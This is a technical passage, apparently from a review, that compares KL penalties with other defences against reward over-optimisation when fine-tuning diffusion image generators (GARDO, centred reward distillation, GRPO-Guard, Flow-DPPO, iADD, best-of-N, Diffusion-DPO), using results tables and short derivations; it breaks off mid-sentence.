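Each run by Jena and colleagues took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. Testing eight coefficients for one generator and one reward therefore took 256 GPU-hours, and testing them for all four combinations of generator and reward took about 1,000. The useful range of coefficients differed a hundredfold between two related generators, so a sweep on one gives little guidance for the other.

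LoRA scaling is another way to control models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters, and it needs only one training run. After training, a developer multiplies the adapter's weights by a factor between 0 and 1, which moves the network part of the way back to the pretrained one. Jena and colleagues compared LoRA scaling with the KL penalty on the same generators. LoRA scaling usually gave the better trade-off between reward and diversity after training on PickScore, but the KL penalty did after training on HPSv2.

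### Restraining only the early steps

Jena and colleagues think that a penalty on every denoising step restrains the wrong part of the process. To keep variety, they argue, the generator should stay close to the reference during the early steps, which determine the layout, and be free to change later. Their method, annealed importance guidance, does this during generation by mixing the predictions of the two networks:

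$$\hat\epsilon(x_t) = \gamma(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, c) + \big(1 - \gamma(t)\big)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)$$

The pretrained model's weight in the prediction, $\gamma(t)$, falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. With a linear schedule, it is 80% when a fifth of the process is complete and 20% when four fifths are complete. The fine-tuned model needs no penalty in training, and users can try several schedules without retraining it. But each mixed step requires a prediction from both networks.

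The mixing rule has a close connection to the penalty coefficient. It corresponds roughly to sampling from $p_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma}\,p_\theta^{1-\gamma}$. If the fine-tuned model were exactly the tilted distribution with coefficient $\beta$, this product at a constant $\gamma$ would be

$$p_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma}\,\big(p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\tilde R/\beta}\big)^{1-\gamma} = p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(1-\gamma)\tilde R/\beta}$$

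up to a normaliser. That is the tilted distribution for the larger coefficient $\beta/(1-\gamma)$, so an equal mix would double the effective $\beta$ after training. The result is only approximate for a diffusion model, because noising the product of two distributions does not give the product of their noised versions. Annealed importance guidance can then be seen as a coefficient that starts out extremely high and falls to its trained value by the end.

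This ordering is almost the reverse of that in the path KL, which weights the late steps most heavily. The guidance therefore mainly preserves the original range of layouts. If a model has learned to add grid patterns or harsh colours in its last steps, the guidance leaves those steps under that model's control.

To measure diversity, Jena and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts and compared them with the pretrained model's images. One of their measures, the spectral distance, compares how widely the image features are spread, not where they are centred, so a change of style does not count as lost diversity. For both generators, their guidance gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than the KL penalty or LoRA scaling, though the advantage was smaller after training on HPSv2.

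The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the KL penalty. Jena and colleagues calculated the penalty's gradient only through the last few denoising steps, as they did for the reward. If they used just one step, as in the rest of their training, the penalty directly restrained only the final step, where by their own account restraint helps variety least. A penalty applied at the early steps might have done better.

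In a user study, 36 people compared sets of nine images, which made repetition visible, and cast more than 1,500 votes. They found the guided images more varied and of higher quality than images from the fine-tuned model without guidance, and no worse at matching the prompt. The result held when every participant's votes had equal total weight. No votes compared guidance with a KL penalty, so the claim that guidance is better depends on automatic measures alone.

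The method is also limited, as Jena and colleagues acknowledge, by its assumption that each kind of picture the pretrained model makes has a high-reward version nearby. That is reasonable for style, but no small change in detail would add a fourth giraffe to a picture of three. The guidance did little to improve how well pictures matched the prompt, and it would probably undo much of what a model learns from GenEval, where the early layout often needs correcting.

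### Finding the best coefficient

Comparing the GenEval and text-rendering runs with and without the penalty clearly shows that it reduces damage in those set-ups. But two coefficients, zero and 0.04, aren't enough to determine which value gives the best images. True quality could be highest at 0.01 or at 0.1, for example.

A wider sweep doesn't solve this by itself. Jena and colleagues measure diversity as similarity to the pretrained model, which has a perfect score by definition. Strengthening the penalty should therefore keep raising measured diversity and lowering reward until the model matches the pretrained one. That curve has no peak, so choosing a point on it requires judging how much reward a given amount of diversity is worth. Deng and colleagues evaluated their sweep with HPSv2 and PickScore, which are themselves proxies and share errors.

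In toy problems, such as the two-dimensional test by Venkatraman and colleagues, researchers know the correct distribution, so they can measure how far a penalised model is from its theoretical optimum, which no image experiment can do. But because they choose the target themselves, there is no gap between proxy and true quality, and reward hacking in the usual sense cannot occur.

Finding the best coefficient for real images would require people to rate models trained with a range of coefficients. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Jena and colleagues did this in their human studies, but the experiment would be feasible. Training with eight coefficients and three seeds each would take 768 GPU-hours, based on the training time Jena and colleagues report. Comparing each coefficient with the untuned model 200 times would take 1,600 votes, about as many as Jena and colleagues collected. The experiment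 would estimate the best coefficient for only one generator, reward and training length.

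## Experiments that compare the penalty with other defences

The sweeps described so far used the same KL coefficient for every image throughout training and measured the penalty against one fixed model. Several newer methods keep the KL penalty but change one of these choices. Others drop the comparison with the pretrained model and limit training in another way.

### Penalising only suspect images

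He and colleagues argue that only images with an inflated proxy reward need a penalty. Nobody can observe the inflation directly, so their method, GARDO, compares rankings. For each image $x$ in a batch, it calculates

$$U(x) = w_{\text{proxy}}(x) - \tfrac12\big[w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x) + w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big]$$

where each $w$ is the share of the batch that $x$ beats on that score. A storefront picture that beats 90% of the batch on OCR accuracy, but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward, gets 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. A picture that beats 90% of the batch on all three gets 0. The KL penalty applies only to the images with the highest $U$. The share is 10% at the start of training, which is two or three images in a group of 24. The two auxiliary scores determine which images receive the penalty, but training does not optimise them.

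Because the gate uses ranks, it cannot detect a decline that affects every image equally. Errors in its auxiliary scores also affect the gate. For example, the aesthetic score tends to be higher for images with visible artefacts.

The penalised share of images is meant to grow when the batch's average $U$ rises above its recent range and shrink when it falls below. Under the published formula, however, all scores without ties have the same average win rate, so only ties can move the average $U$ away from zero. Ties are common with rule-based rewards, and as more images earn a full score, the average $U$ falls and the penalised share shrinks, although over-optimisation is most likely late in training. In the published runs, the share stayed near 10%.

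GARDO's second change is to update the reference model during training. The current model becomes the new reference whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 gradient steps at the latest. He et al. argue that a fixed reference increasingly holds training back as the generator improves.

GARDO's third change rewards variety by multiplying each positive advantage by the image's cosine distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, using features from the vision network DINOv3. If two images each have an advantage of +1 and their nearest-neighbour distances are 0.1 and 0.3, their advantages become 0.1 and 0.3. Exact duplicates have a distance of zero, so they get no reinforcement. Negative advantages stay unchanged, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual.

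The factor is usually well below 1, although He and colleagues describe it as amplifying the reward for diverse images. The pretrained model's images for the same prompt are about 0.22 apart on average, and nearest neighbours are closer. Unless the code rescales the factor, it shrinks almost every positive advantage, and training then works mostly by making below-average images less likely.

### GARDO's results

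He et al. fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps and measured the other scores on DrawBench prompts. "No normalisation" means the advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 15.6 |
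| GRPO, β = 0, no normalisation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 4.91 | 0.79 | 15.9 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01, no normalisation | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 25.0 |

The third and fourth rows show the effect of the ordinary KL penalty alone. It lowered GenEval by 13 points, raised HPSv3 from well below the untuned model's value to above it, and preserved almost all of the original diversity. Removing the normalisation raised HPSv3 by only 0.18.

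GARDO matched the GenEval score reached without a penalty and prevented about 85% of the drop in HPSv3. The gate and the moving reference account for about 63%, and the diversity weighting for the rest. He et al. list the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen metrics, but the gate uses both, so HPSv3 and PickScore are better evidence. On these two, GARDO scored slightly below the untuned model, while the ordinary penalty scored above it.

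The ordinary penalty in this table is stronger than it looks from its coefficient. Normalisation effectively multiplies the penalty's coefficient by the group's standard deviation, so a coefficient of 0.01 without normalisation is stricter than 0.04 with it whenever the standard deviation is below 0.25. GARDO's pseudocode keeps the normalisation.

GARDO also applies its coefficient of 0.04 to only 10% of the images, an average of 0.004 per image, so part of its advantage may come from a weaker total penalty. Showing that the gate matters would require a run that applies 0.004 to every image or one that penalises a random 10%, and the table includes neither.

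The results for text rendering are similar. After 600 steps, GARDO reached an OCR accuracy of 0.92 with an HPSv3 score of 9.75. The ordinary penalty gave 0.86 and 9.89, and training without a penalty gave 0.93 and 8.11. When He and colleagues continued training with GARDO to 1,400 steps, accuracy rose to 0.96 and HPSv3 fell to 9.51.

Another experiment in the same paper used the auxiliary scores directly, with a reward made of 80% OCR accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward, and no KL penalty. OCR accuracy rose much more slowly than with GARDO. The comparison does not show which method gives better images at equal accuracy.

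In a counting task, He and colleagues trained on prompts for one to nine objects and tested on ten and eleven.

| Training (2,000 steps) | Accuracy on 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

The larger coefficient made it harder for the model to learn a skill that the pretrained model lacked. The smaller one lowered accuracy on the trained counts by 21 points but had almost no effect on new counts. Some of the unpenalised model's gain was therefore specific to the counts it was trained on.

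### Does the penalty cost reward or only time?

GARDO, by He and colleagues, concludes that KL regularisation sacrifices efficiency, and its main comparisons use equal numbers of training steps. Its table lists a GenEval score of 0.81 for Flow-GRPO with the penalty. Liu and colleagues' penalised Flow-GRPO run reached 0.95 after longer training, so the 0.81 may come from an unfinished run.

In a partial test, He and colleagues use DiffusionNFT, a method Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025. DiffusionNFT generates images, adds noise to them as in pretraining, and trains the model to predict velocities that point towards high-reward images and away from low-reward ones. It doesn't compute the probability of each denoising step, so it can use a fast deterministic sampler.

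| DiffusionNFT trained on GenEval | Steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Aesthetic | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 4.23 | 11.8 |
| β = 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 4.87 | 13.9 |
| β = 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 4.55 | 13.7 |
| With GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 12.17 | 5.23 | 14.6 |

Tripling the training time raised the penalised run's GenEval score from 0.72 to 0.90, so most of the shortfall in reward came from slower learning. But HPSv3 and aesthetic scores fell as the reward rose, whereas Liu and colleagues reported no loss of image quality in Flow-GRPO. HPSv3 was still much higher with the penalty (10.04 at a GenEval score of 0.90) than without it (5.66 at 0.94).

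GARDO had the better result on every measure in the table and reached a higher GenEval score, so this experiment is stronger evidence for GARDO than the GRPO experiment is. However, none of the runs preserved the untuned model's diversity of 21.8, and even GARDO's was a third lower.

### What anchors a model whose reference moves?

After GARDO first resets its reference to the current model, its loss no longer includes the pretrained model. A run of 2,000 steps has about 20 or more resets. Exceeding the KL threshold triggers a reset, which returns the penalty to zero, so the threshold does not limit how far the model can move from the pretrained one.

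*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the risk of resetting the reference model. As with D3PO's repeated epochs, $K$ rounds that each reach their optimum have the same effect as one run with coefficient $\beta/K$, so twenty rounds at $\beta = 0.04$ would equal one run at 0.002. This equivalence does not predict GARDO's actual drift, because its rounds are too short to reach their optima and most images in them carry no penalty. It does show that the resets remove any fixed limit on drift, so GARDO's protection has to come from the choice of penalised images, the small size of each update and the decision to stop training.

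Zhu and colleagues add a second penalty relative to the fixed pretrained model. A short calculation shows how much this changes. Let $\beta_{\text{old}}$ be the coefficient for the moving reference and $\beta_{\text{init}}$ the one for the pretrained model, and suppose that each round reaches its optimum. After $k$ rounds, the model is the pretrained distribution reweighted by $\exp(c_k r)$, with

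$$c_{k+1} = \frac{\beta_{\text{old}}\,c_k + 1}{\beta_{\text{old}} + \beta_{\text{init}}}, \qquad c_k \to \frac{1}{\beta_{\text{init}}}$$

For $\beta_{\text{old}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{init}} = 0.1$, the tilt $c_k$ is 0.9 after one round, 6.1 after ten, and never exceeds 10. Without the fixed anchor, it is 10 after ten rounds and 100 after a hundred. The moving reference thus affects how fast the model approaches its limit, and the fixed anchor determines where the limit is. (The calculation assumes a fixed reward scale, whereas Zhu and colleagues normalise rewards within each group.)

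### Centred reward distillation

The main loss of their method generalises the regression that Deng and colleagues used on pairs. For a group of images with the same prompt, it subtracts the group's average from both the rewards and the implicit rewards, which cancels $\log Z$. The model then has to match the two sets of differences:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[(r_i - \bar r) - (\hat R_i - \bar R)\Big]^2$$

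Like Diffusion-DPO, the method estimates the implicit reward $\hat R_i$ from denoising errors on noised images. The estimate uses a moving reference that slowly follows the trained model. When Zhu and colleagues made the reference follow more quickly, the reward rose faster, but the KL divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable, and the text-rendering model produced plain lettering on flat backgrounds.

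The fixed anchor is the pretrained model with *classifier-free guidance*, a common sampling technique that exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. The trained model generates without guidance, which saves computation, but the pretrained model makes much worse images without it. A penalty relative to the unguided pretrained model would pull training towards those worse images.

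The strength of the penalty depends on each image's proxy reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\beta(x) = \tilde R(x)\,\beta_{\text{init}}$$

An image with a score of 0.2 receives a fifth of the full penalty, so low-scoring images can move further from the pretrained model than high-scoring ones. As the average GenEval score rises from 0.63 to 0.93, the average penalty increases by about half. Zhu and colleagues compare the idea to GARDO's gate, but GARDO penalises disagreement between scores, whereas the adaptive coefficient penalises a good image as much as an exploit with the same proxy reward.

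The penalty also weights all noise levels equally, unlike Flow-GRPO's path KL. It therefore puts relatively more restraint on the early steps, where flat backgrounds and oversized lettering are likely to begin.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compared the result with Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT.

| Reward | Method | Task score | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
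|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untuned model | 0.63 GenEval, 0.59 OCR | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 0.279 |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 0.274 |
| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 5.30 | 0.63 | 22.07 | 0.253 |
| GenEval | Centred reward distillation | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 | 22.48 | 0.284 |
| OCR | Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 0.282 |
| OCR | DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 | 20.53 | 0.196 |
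| OCR | Centred reward distillation | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 | 22.40 | 0.281 |

DiffusionNFT reached the highest OCR accuracy, but its ImageReward fell from 0.87 to −0.81. Zhu and colleagues report an early checkpoint, from before its reward hacking became severe, so the comparison if anything favours DiffusionNFT. Their new method and Flow-GRPO, with its ordinary fixed penalty, both preserved quality much better. On text rendering, the two have the same accuracy and almost the same held-out scores, though Flow-GRPO's ImageReward is slightly higher. The main benefit of the newer method is speed, since training on noised images converges considerably faster than training on whole denoising paths.

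The table does not show the effect of the adaptive penalty alone, because centred reward distillation also differs from DiffusionNFT in its loss and its sampling model. Zhu and colleagues tested the penalty more directly in two other experiments. They turned the adaptive scaling on and off within their own method, and the adaptive version learned faster with little visible loss of quality. They also added the adaptive penalty to DiffusionNFT, which kept a high GenEval score and produced fewer blank white backgrounds. Both results are based on learning curves and sample images, without held-out scores.

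Zhu and colleagues also show that DiffusionNFT is closer to KL-regularised training than it appears from its loss. With a fixed reference, its optimal velocity corresponds to tilting the reference distribution by $\exp(2r/\beta)$. The match is only approximate because, at high noise, DiffusionNFT uses the exponential of the average reward, while the tilted distribution requires the average of the exponential. The two differ most when an image layout formed early in sampling leads to a high reward only occasionally.

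### Anchoring to data

A model that learns only from its own samples can stop producing some kinds of picture and never receive a training signal to restore them. Zhu and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method and suggest a data-based penalty as one remedy. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye et al., 2025) develops such a penalty. It uses the forward KL divergence to keep the model close to a fixed dataset, so the ordinary denoising loss on that dataset replaces the usual penalty for departing from the pretrained model.

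The forward KL preserves coverage well, but it is weak against exploits that the data do not contain. In the example with three kinds of image, the optimum under the forward penalty at $\beta = 1$ had 83% exploits. Removing every exploit from the data would not change that figure, because the forward KL only requires the model to keep some probability on the data and does not constrain where the rest goes. A data anchor could therefore work well alongside a reverse KL penalty, which does respond to new kinds of image.

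### Repairing the limit on each update

GRPO also restrains updates by clipping probability ratios. Clipping is meant to stop an update from raising the probability of an above-average image, or lowering that of a below-average one, by too much. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports that the limit on increases doesn't work for flow-matching models. In Flow-GRPO, no ratio exceeded the upper limit, and ratios fell below the lower limit only at the final denoising step.

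*Flow-DPPO* shows that the log-ratio of a sampled step is $mz - m^2/2$, where $m$ is the distance between the new and old predicted means, divided by the noise's standard deviation, and $z$ is a standard normal variable. The second term lowers the ratio whenever the two means differ.

For Stable Diffusion 3.5 at 512 × 512 pixels, a compressed image has 65,536 coordinates. If the code averages the log-ratio over coordinates, as a clipping range of only 0.0001 suggests, a ratio exceeds the upper limit when

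$$mz - \frac{m^2}{2} > 65{,}536 \times 0.0001 \approx 6.55$$

This requires $z > 6.55/m + m/2$, and the right side is never less than 3.62. The upper limit applies to at most about one sample in 7,000, however large the update is, so training can keep reinforcing high-scoring images with almost no restraint. By contrast, half of all samples fall below the lower limit at $m = 3.62$.

GRPO-Guard normalises the ratios so that they spread evenly around 1, which makes both limits effective at every denoising step. In a human evaluation with 100 image pairs per task, raters clearly preferred its images to those of the baselines after training on GenEval and on text rendering. None of these runs used a KL penalty. GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate than the baselines, 0.0001 instead of 0.0003 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which may have contributed to the slower decline in quality.

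The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* compares its method directly with the penalty on text rendering, running Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard each with no penalty and with $\beta = 0.04$. Adding the penalty made Flow-GRPO learn much more slowly. GRPO-Guard learned faster and more steadily, and with the penalty it consistently outperformed penalised Flow-GRPO, including on a held-out quality score. The results appear only as training curves, so it is hard to say how much quality the penalty and the corrected clipping each preserved at equal OCR accuracy. They do show that the two are compatible, so developers have little reason to treat them as alternatives.

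The supplement also shows that, at high noise, an over-optimised model's predicted clean image already had a simple, uniform layout, with the main objects and hardly any surroundings. At low noise, the same model had lost much of its ability to refine detail and left noise in the finished picture. A penalty concentrated on the late steps, like Flow-GRPO's path KL, would act mainly on the low-noise problems.

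### Limiting the exact divergence of each update

*Flow-DPPO* replaces ratio clipping with a limit on the exact KL divergence between the model before and after an update. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the method blocks any sample whose gradient would push the model further away. It still allows gradients that bring the model back, and training collapsed when these were blocked too.

This KL divergence compares the current model with the previous one, not with the pretrained generator, so limiting it at each update does not limit the total change. For Gaussians of equal width, the divergence grows with the square of the distance between their means. If 1,000 updates each have a divergence of $10^{-6}$, the total divergence from the starting model is about $10^{-3}$ when their directions are unrelated and 1 when they all point the same way. Flow-DPPO's objective therefore keeps a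 separate KL penalty relative to the pretrained model.

Even so, the generators usually ended closer to the pretrained one. After Stable Diffusion 3.5 was trained on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, its KL from the pretrained model was 0.0012 with Flow-DPPO, 0.0021 with GRPO-Guard and 0.0023 with Flow-GRPO. But the 9-billion-parameter generator FLUX.2 drifted further with GRPO-Guard than with Flow-GRPO. With the CPS sampler, it drifted almost three times as far with Flow-DPPO as with ordinary clipping.

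When GenEval2 was the only reward, quality scores on unfamiliar prompts first rose and then fell under every method. They fell less with Flow-DPPO, so its limit on each update slowed the loss of general ability but did not prevent it.

A second set of runs combined several rewards. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flow-DPPO raised GenEval2 from 12.4 to 48.1, compared with 47.8 for GRPO-Guard, 42.5 for DiffusionNFT and 39.9 for Flow-GRPO. With the CPS sampler, it reached 51.6. HPSv2 on unfamiliar prompts was 0.360 for Flow-DPPO and between 0.349 and 0.355 for the other three. These runs appear to have trained on HPSv2 as well, so the score measures whether the gains carry over to new prompts but is not a held-out metric. The comparisons vary the update rule rather than $\beta$, so they cannot show how well Flow-DPPO would work without its penalty for diverging from the pretrained model.

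### Updating fewer denoising steps

*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) restricts which denoising steps training can change, and maximises reward with no KL term. Training first updates 5 of the 20 steps, then 10, 15 and finally all 20, with 10 iterations at each stage.

Two theoretical results motivate this schedule. First, updating steps spread over the whole process changes the finished image more than updating the same number of late steps, because an early change passes through all the later ones. Second, updating fewer steps contracts the model's output distribution less. To test the second result, Neupane and colleagues measured the logarithm of how much the generator expands or shrinks small volumes as it turns noise into an image. A less negative value means less contraction. At equal computation, the value was −25,963 with sparse updates and −27,568 with updates to every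 step, a difference of 3.7 standard errors. However, the measure cannot distinguish useful variety from visual noise.

The method also changes which samples it learns from. It follows four partly denoised images per prompt, and every five steps it drops unpromising ones and duplicates promising ones. This raises the reward of the training samples and makes rare successes more likely to appear among them.

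Neupane and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on unusual prompts such as "a whale riding a bike", with CLIPScore as the reward. One comparison used prompts about animals and their activities. They measured success on rare prompts, those on which the pretrained model did poorly, as the share of images that exceeded a fixed CLIPScore threshold. DanceGRPO and BranchGRPO are two other versions of GRPO for image generators.

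| Method | CLIPScore | Success on rare prompts | Inception Score | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealed importance guidance | 0.353 | 18% | 1.315 | 0.753 |
| BranchGRPO | 0.385 | 57% | 1.292 | 0.745 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.389 | 62% | 1.275 | 0.762 |
| iADD | 0.383 | 78% | 1.304 | 0.769 |
| iADD with GRPO | 0.413 | 88% | 1.294 | 0.778 |

At nearly the same CLIPScore, iADD succeeded on more of the hard prompts than the two GRPO methods and scored slightly higher on both diversity measures, Inception Score and LPIPS. The Inception Score uses an image classifier and is high when images receive confident but different labels. A value of 1 means no variety, and all five methods score between 1.27 and 1.32, so the differences are small. LPIPS measures visual differences between images for the same prompt. Annealed importance guidance has the highest Inception Score but ranks fourth on LPIPS.

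CLIPScore is both the training reward and the measure of success here, so these figures cannot reveal whether a model exploited it. The human study is more informative. Forty raters who did not know which method had made which image chose the best of four for each of 30 prompts, and they chose iADD more often than DDPO or B²-DiffuRL, an earlier method that updates mainly late steps. (Neupane and colleagues count 4,800 judgements, which matches 1,200 choices with four images each.)

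Neupane and colleagues got a higher Inception Score with five steps chosen from the whole denoising process than with five late steps. This appears to conflict with the results of Jena and colleagues, who keep the early steps close to the pretrained model to preserve variety. The difference in tasks may explain this. A picture of a whale on a bicycle requires a new layout, which late steps cannot provide, whereas PickScore and HPSv2 can rise through changes in style. That would also explain why annealed importance guidance, the method of Jena and colleagues, succeeded on so few of the rare prompts.

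Sparse updates can replace the KL penalty, at least in runs this short (40 iterations). At first they restrict how the model can change, but in the final stage every step is trainable and the loss has no term that pulls the model back toward its starting point.

### Correcting the score

Some defences adjust the training signal rather than the generator. TextNorm, the adjusted reward of Kim, Jeong and colleagues, measures how much better an image fits its prompt than similar prompts with a different meaning. A picture that scores equally well for "three giraffes" and "four giraffes" then gets a low reward, because its high score does not depend on the number. The adjustment corrects this kind of error but not defects such as damaged textures, which is consistent with the finding that the resulting images matched their prompts better but looked worse.

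TDPO-R, also from 2024, uses a second network, the critic, to estimate rewards at intermediate denoising steps. It periodically resets the critic's most active neurons, on the assumption that they have overfitted to early training samples. The reset changes how the generator learns from a reward but does not correct the reward.

Both methods can be used with a KL penalty, as can ArtifactReward, which adds a score for visible defects. A better proxy reward makes exploits rarer or less rewarding, which changes the values of $\beta$ that are too low to prevent over-optimisation.

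### Leaving the network unchanged

Test-time methods apply the reward during generation, without fine-tuning the generator. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, use sequential Monte Carlo. Their method denoises many candidates together, duplicates those with high predicted rewards and drops others, so that the finished images approximately follow the tilted distribution.

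Test-time sampling avoids training failures, such as mode collapse from a poor optimiser, but it has the same target as the KL penalty, the tilted distribution. In the example with three kinds of image, a perfect sampler with $\beta = 0.5$ would still return 91% exploits, because they make up 91% of that distribution. Test-time sampling therefore replaces the KL term in training, but the choice of $\beta$ matters just as much.

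Best-of-$N$ sampling is simpler and has a different target distribution, in which no image can be more than $N$ times as likely as under the pretrained model. The results below are for the same example, where exploits have a probability of 0.0001.

| Images per prompt, $N$ | Good | Exploit | Mean true reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 0.3% | 0.95 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 2.3 |
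| 10,000 | 37% | 63% | −0.26 | 6.0 |

With a KL penalty, no coefficient gave a mean true reward above 0.2. Best-of-100 reached 0.98 at a KL of 2.3, while the tilted distribution at $\beta = 0.75$ had a mean true reward of only 0.05 despite its smaller KL of 1.4. Best-of-$N$ limits how much more likely any image can become, which prevents a rare exploit from dominating the samples. The KL penalty allows an exploit to dominate if its excess reward is large enough. Best-of-$N$ loses its advantage once $N$ is large enough for exploits to appear regularly among the candidates.

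Best-of-$N$ sampling makes generation take $N$ times as long for every prompt. Zhu and colleagues measured it on GenEval for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium and found that the score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of $N$, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of images again. A fine-tuned generator can match or exceed those scores with a single image, so developers who serve many users still train the network and need some defence during training.

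## Evidence on models trained by direct preference optimisation

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL with Diffusion-DPO on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic V2, and released both models. They designed their experiment to measure improvement in preference, not the effects of training for too long, so the evidence on over-optimisation comes from later work, some of which re-evaluated the released models.

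*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* tests several released models on the 424 test prompts of Pick-a-Pic V2. It measures how often each model's image outscores the image from its untuned base model, so 50% means no change.

| Released model | PickScore | HPSv3 | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, SDXL | 72% | 68% | 53% | 62% | 66% |
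| MaPO, SDXL | 56% | 62% | 68% | 50% | 68% |
| SPO, SDXL | 89% | 96% | 82% | 33% | 79% |
| Diffusion-DPO, SD 1.5 | 76% | 66% | 65% | 56% | 61% |
| Diffusion-KTO, SD 1.5 | 73% | 76% | 69% | 59% | 75% |
| SPO, SD 1.5 | 71% | 65% | 68% | 39% | 61% |

Each rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The two Diffusion-DPO models made modest gains on every score, although the 53% rate on the aesthetic score could be due to chance. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* reports similar rates for the same two models. PickScore is not a fully independent measure of these models, because it was also trained on Pick-a-Pic choices.

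SPO's results look more like over-optimisation. Its SDXL model beat the base model on HPSv3 for 96% of prompts but lost for two thirds of them on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The SD 1.5 version also scored lower than its base model on CLIP. SPO trains on new samples scored by a preference model, whereas Diffusion-DPO trains on a fixed set of human choices. However, CLIP is a crude measure, and SPO's developers were mainly trying to improve aesthetics, so they may have accepted a somewhat worse match to the prompt.

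MaPO's loss function has no reference model, yet its CLIP rate stayed at 50%. So a reference model was not needed to avoid that drop in fit, at least for a model that changed as little on PickScore as MaPO's did.

### How well the implicit reward ranks new pairs

DPO's derivation treats the fine-tuned generator as a reward model. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* tests this directly on 5,000 pairs from the Pick-a-Pic V2 validation set, measuring how often the implicit reward was higher for the image that people preferred.

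The implicit reward of the released Diffusion-DPO model was right 48.3% of the time, compared with 50.7% for Diffusion-KTO and 51.3% for DSPO. The standard error is about 0.7 points, so Diffusion-DPO did slightly worse than guessing, even though this kind of training had improved its images on all five automatic scores. The implicit reward is an average over noise levels and random noises, and a rough estimate of it would push the accuracy towards 50%. This may explain part of the low accuracy but not all of it, because the paper's own method reached 60.1% on the same test.

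A supervised baseline gives another reason to doubt that the gains depend on DPO's pairwise loss. The researchers fine-tuned SD 1.5 on only the preferred images, using the ordinary denoising loss. Averaged over five scores, this model beat the untuned one 76.8% of the time, while their own run of Diffusion-DPO beat it 69.4% of the time. Many images in the dataset are better than those SD 1.5 makes, so imitating the preferred ones helps a great deal.

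### When the model gets worse at both images

The Diffusion-DPO loss can fall even while the network gets worse at denoising both images in a pair. Language-model researchers call the equivalent problem likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes it as a tendency for both responses' probabilities to go to zero, and cites eleven earlier papers on it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same decline on test data and names similarity between the two responses as an important cause, and two images for one prompt are often similar too.

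In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for displacement in an image generator by fine-tuning SD 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO for 2,000 steps and tracking the denoising error on preferred and rejected images separately. Both errors tended to rise while the margin kept widening, and sample images could get worse as training went on.

If the proxy is the implicit reward, this is over-optimisation without a separate reward model. Training improved the margin it was meant to improve, but the model became worse at denoising the images people had chosen. Denoising error measures image quality only indirectly, so the sample images are an important part of the evidence.

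Fu and colleagues' remedy reduces the influence of the rejected image whenever it would harm the preferred one. Let $g^w$ and $g^l$ be the gradients of the two errors, and let $\lambda$ be the weight on the rejected image. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the error on the preferred image by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}^w \approx -\eta\left(\|g^w\|^2 - \lambda\, g^w\!\cdot g^l\right)$$

If $\|g^w\|^2 = 1$ and $g^w\cdot g^l = 2$, ordinary DPO ($\lambda = 1$) raises the error by $\eta$, while $\lambda = 0.5$ leaves it unchanged. When the inner product is zero or negative, no positive $\lambda$ raises the error.

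Computing these gradients for all the network's weights would take too much memory and time. Fu and colleagues use the gradients at the network's output instead, and set

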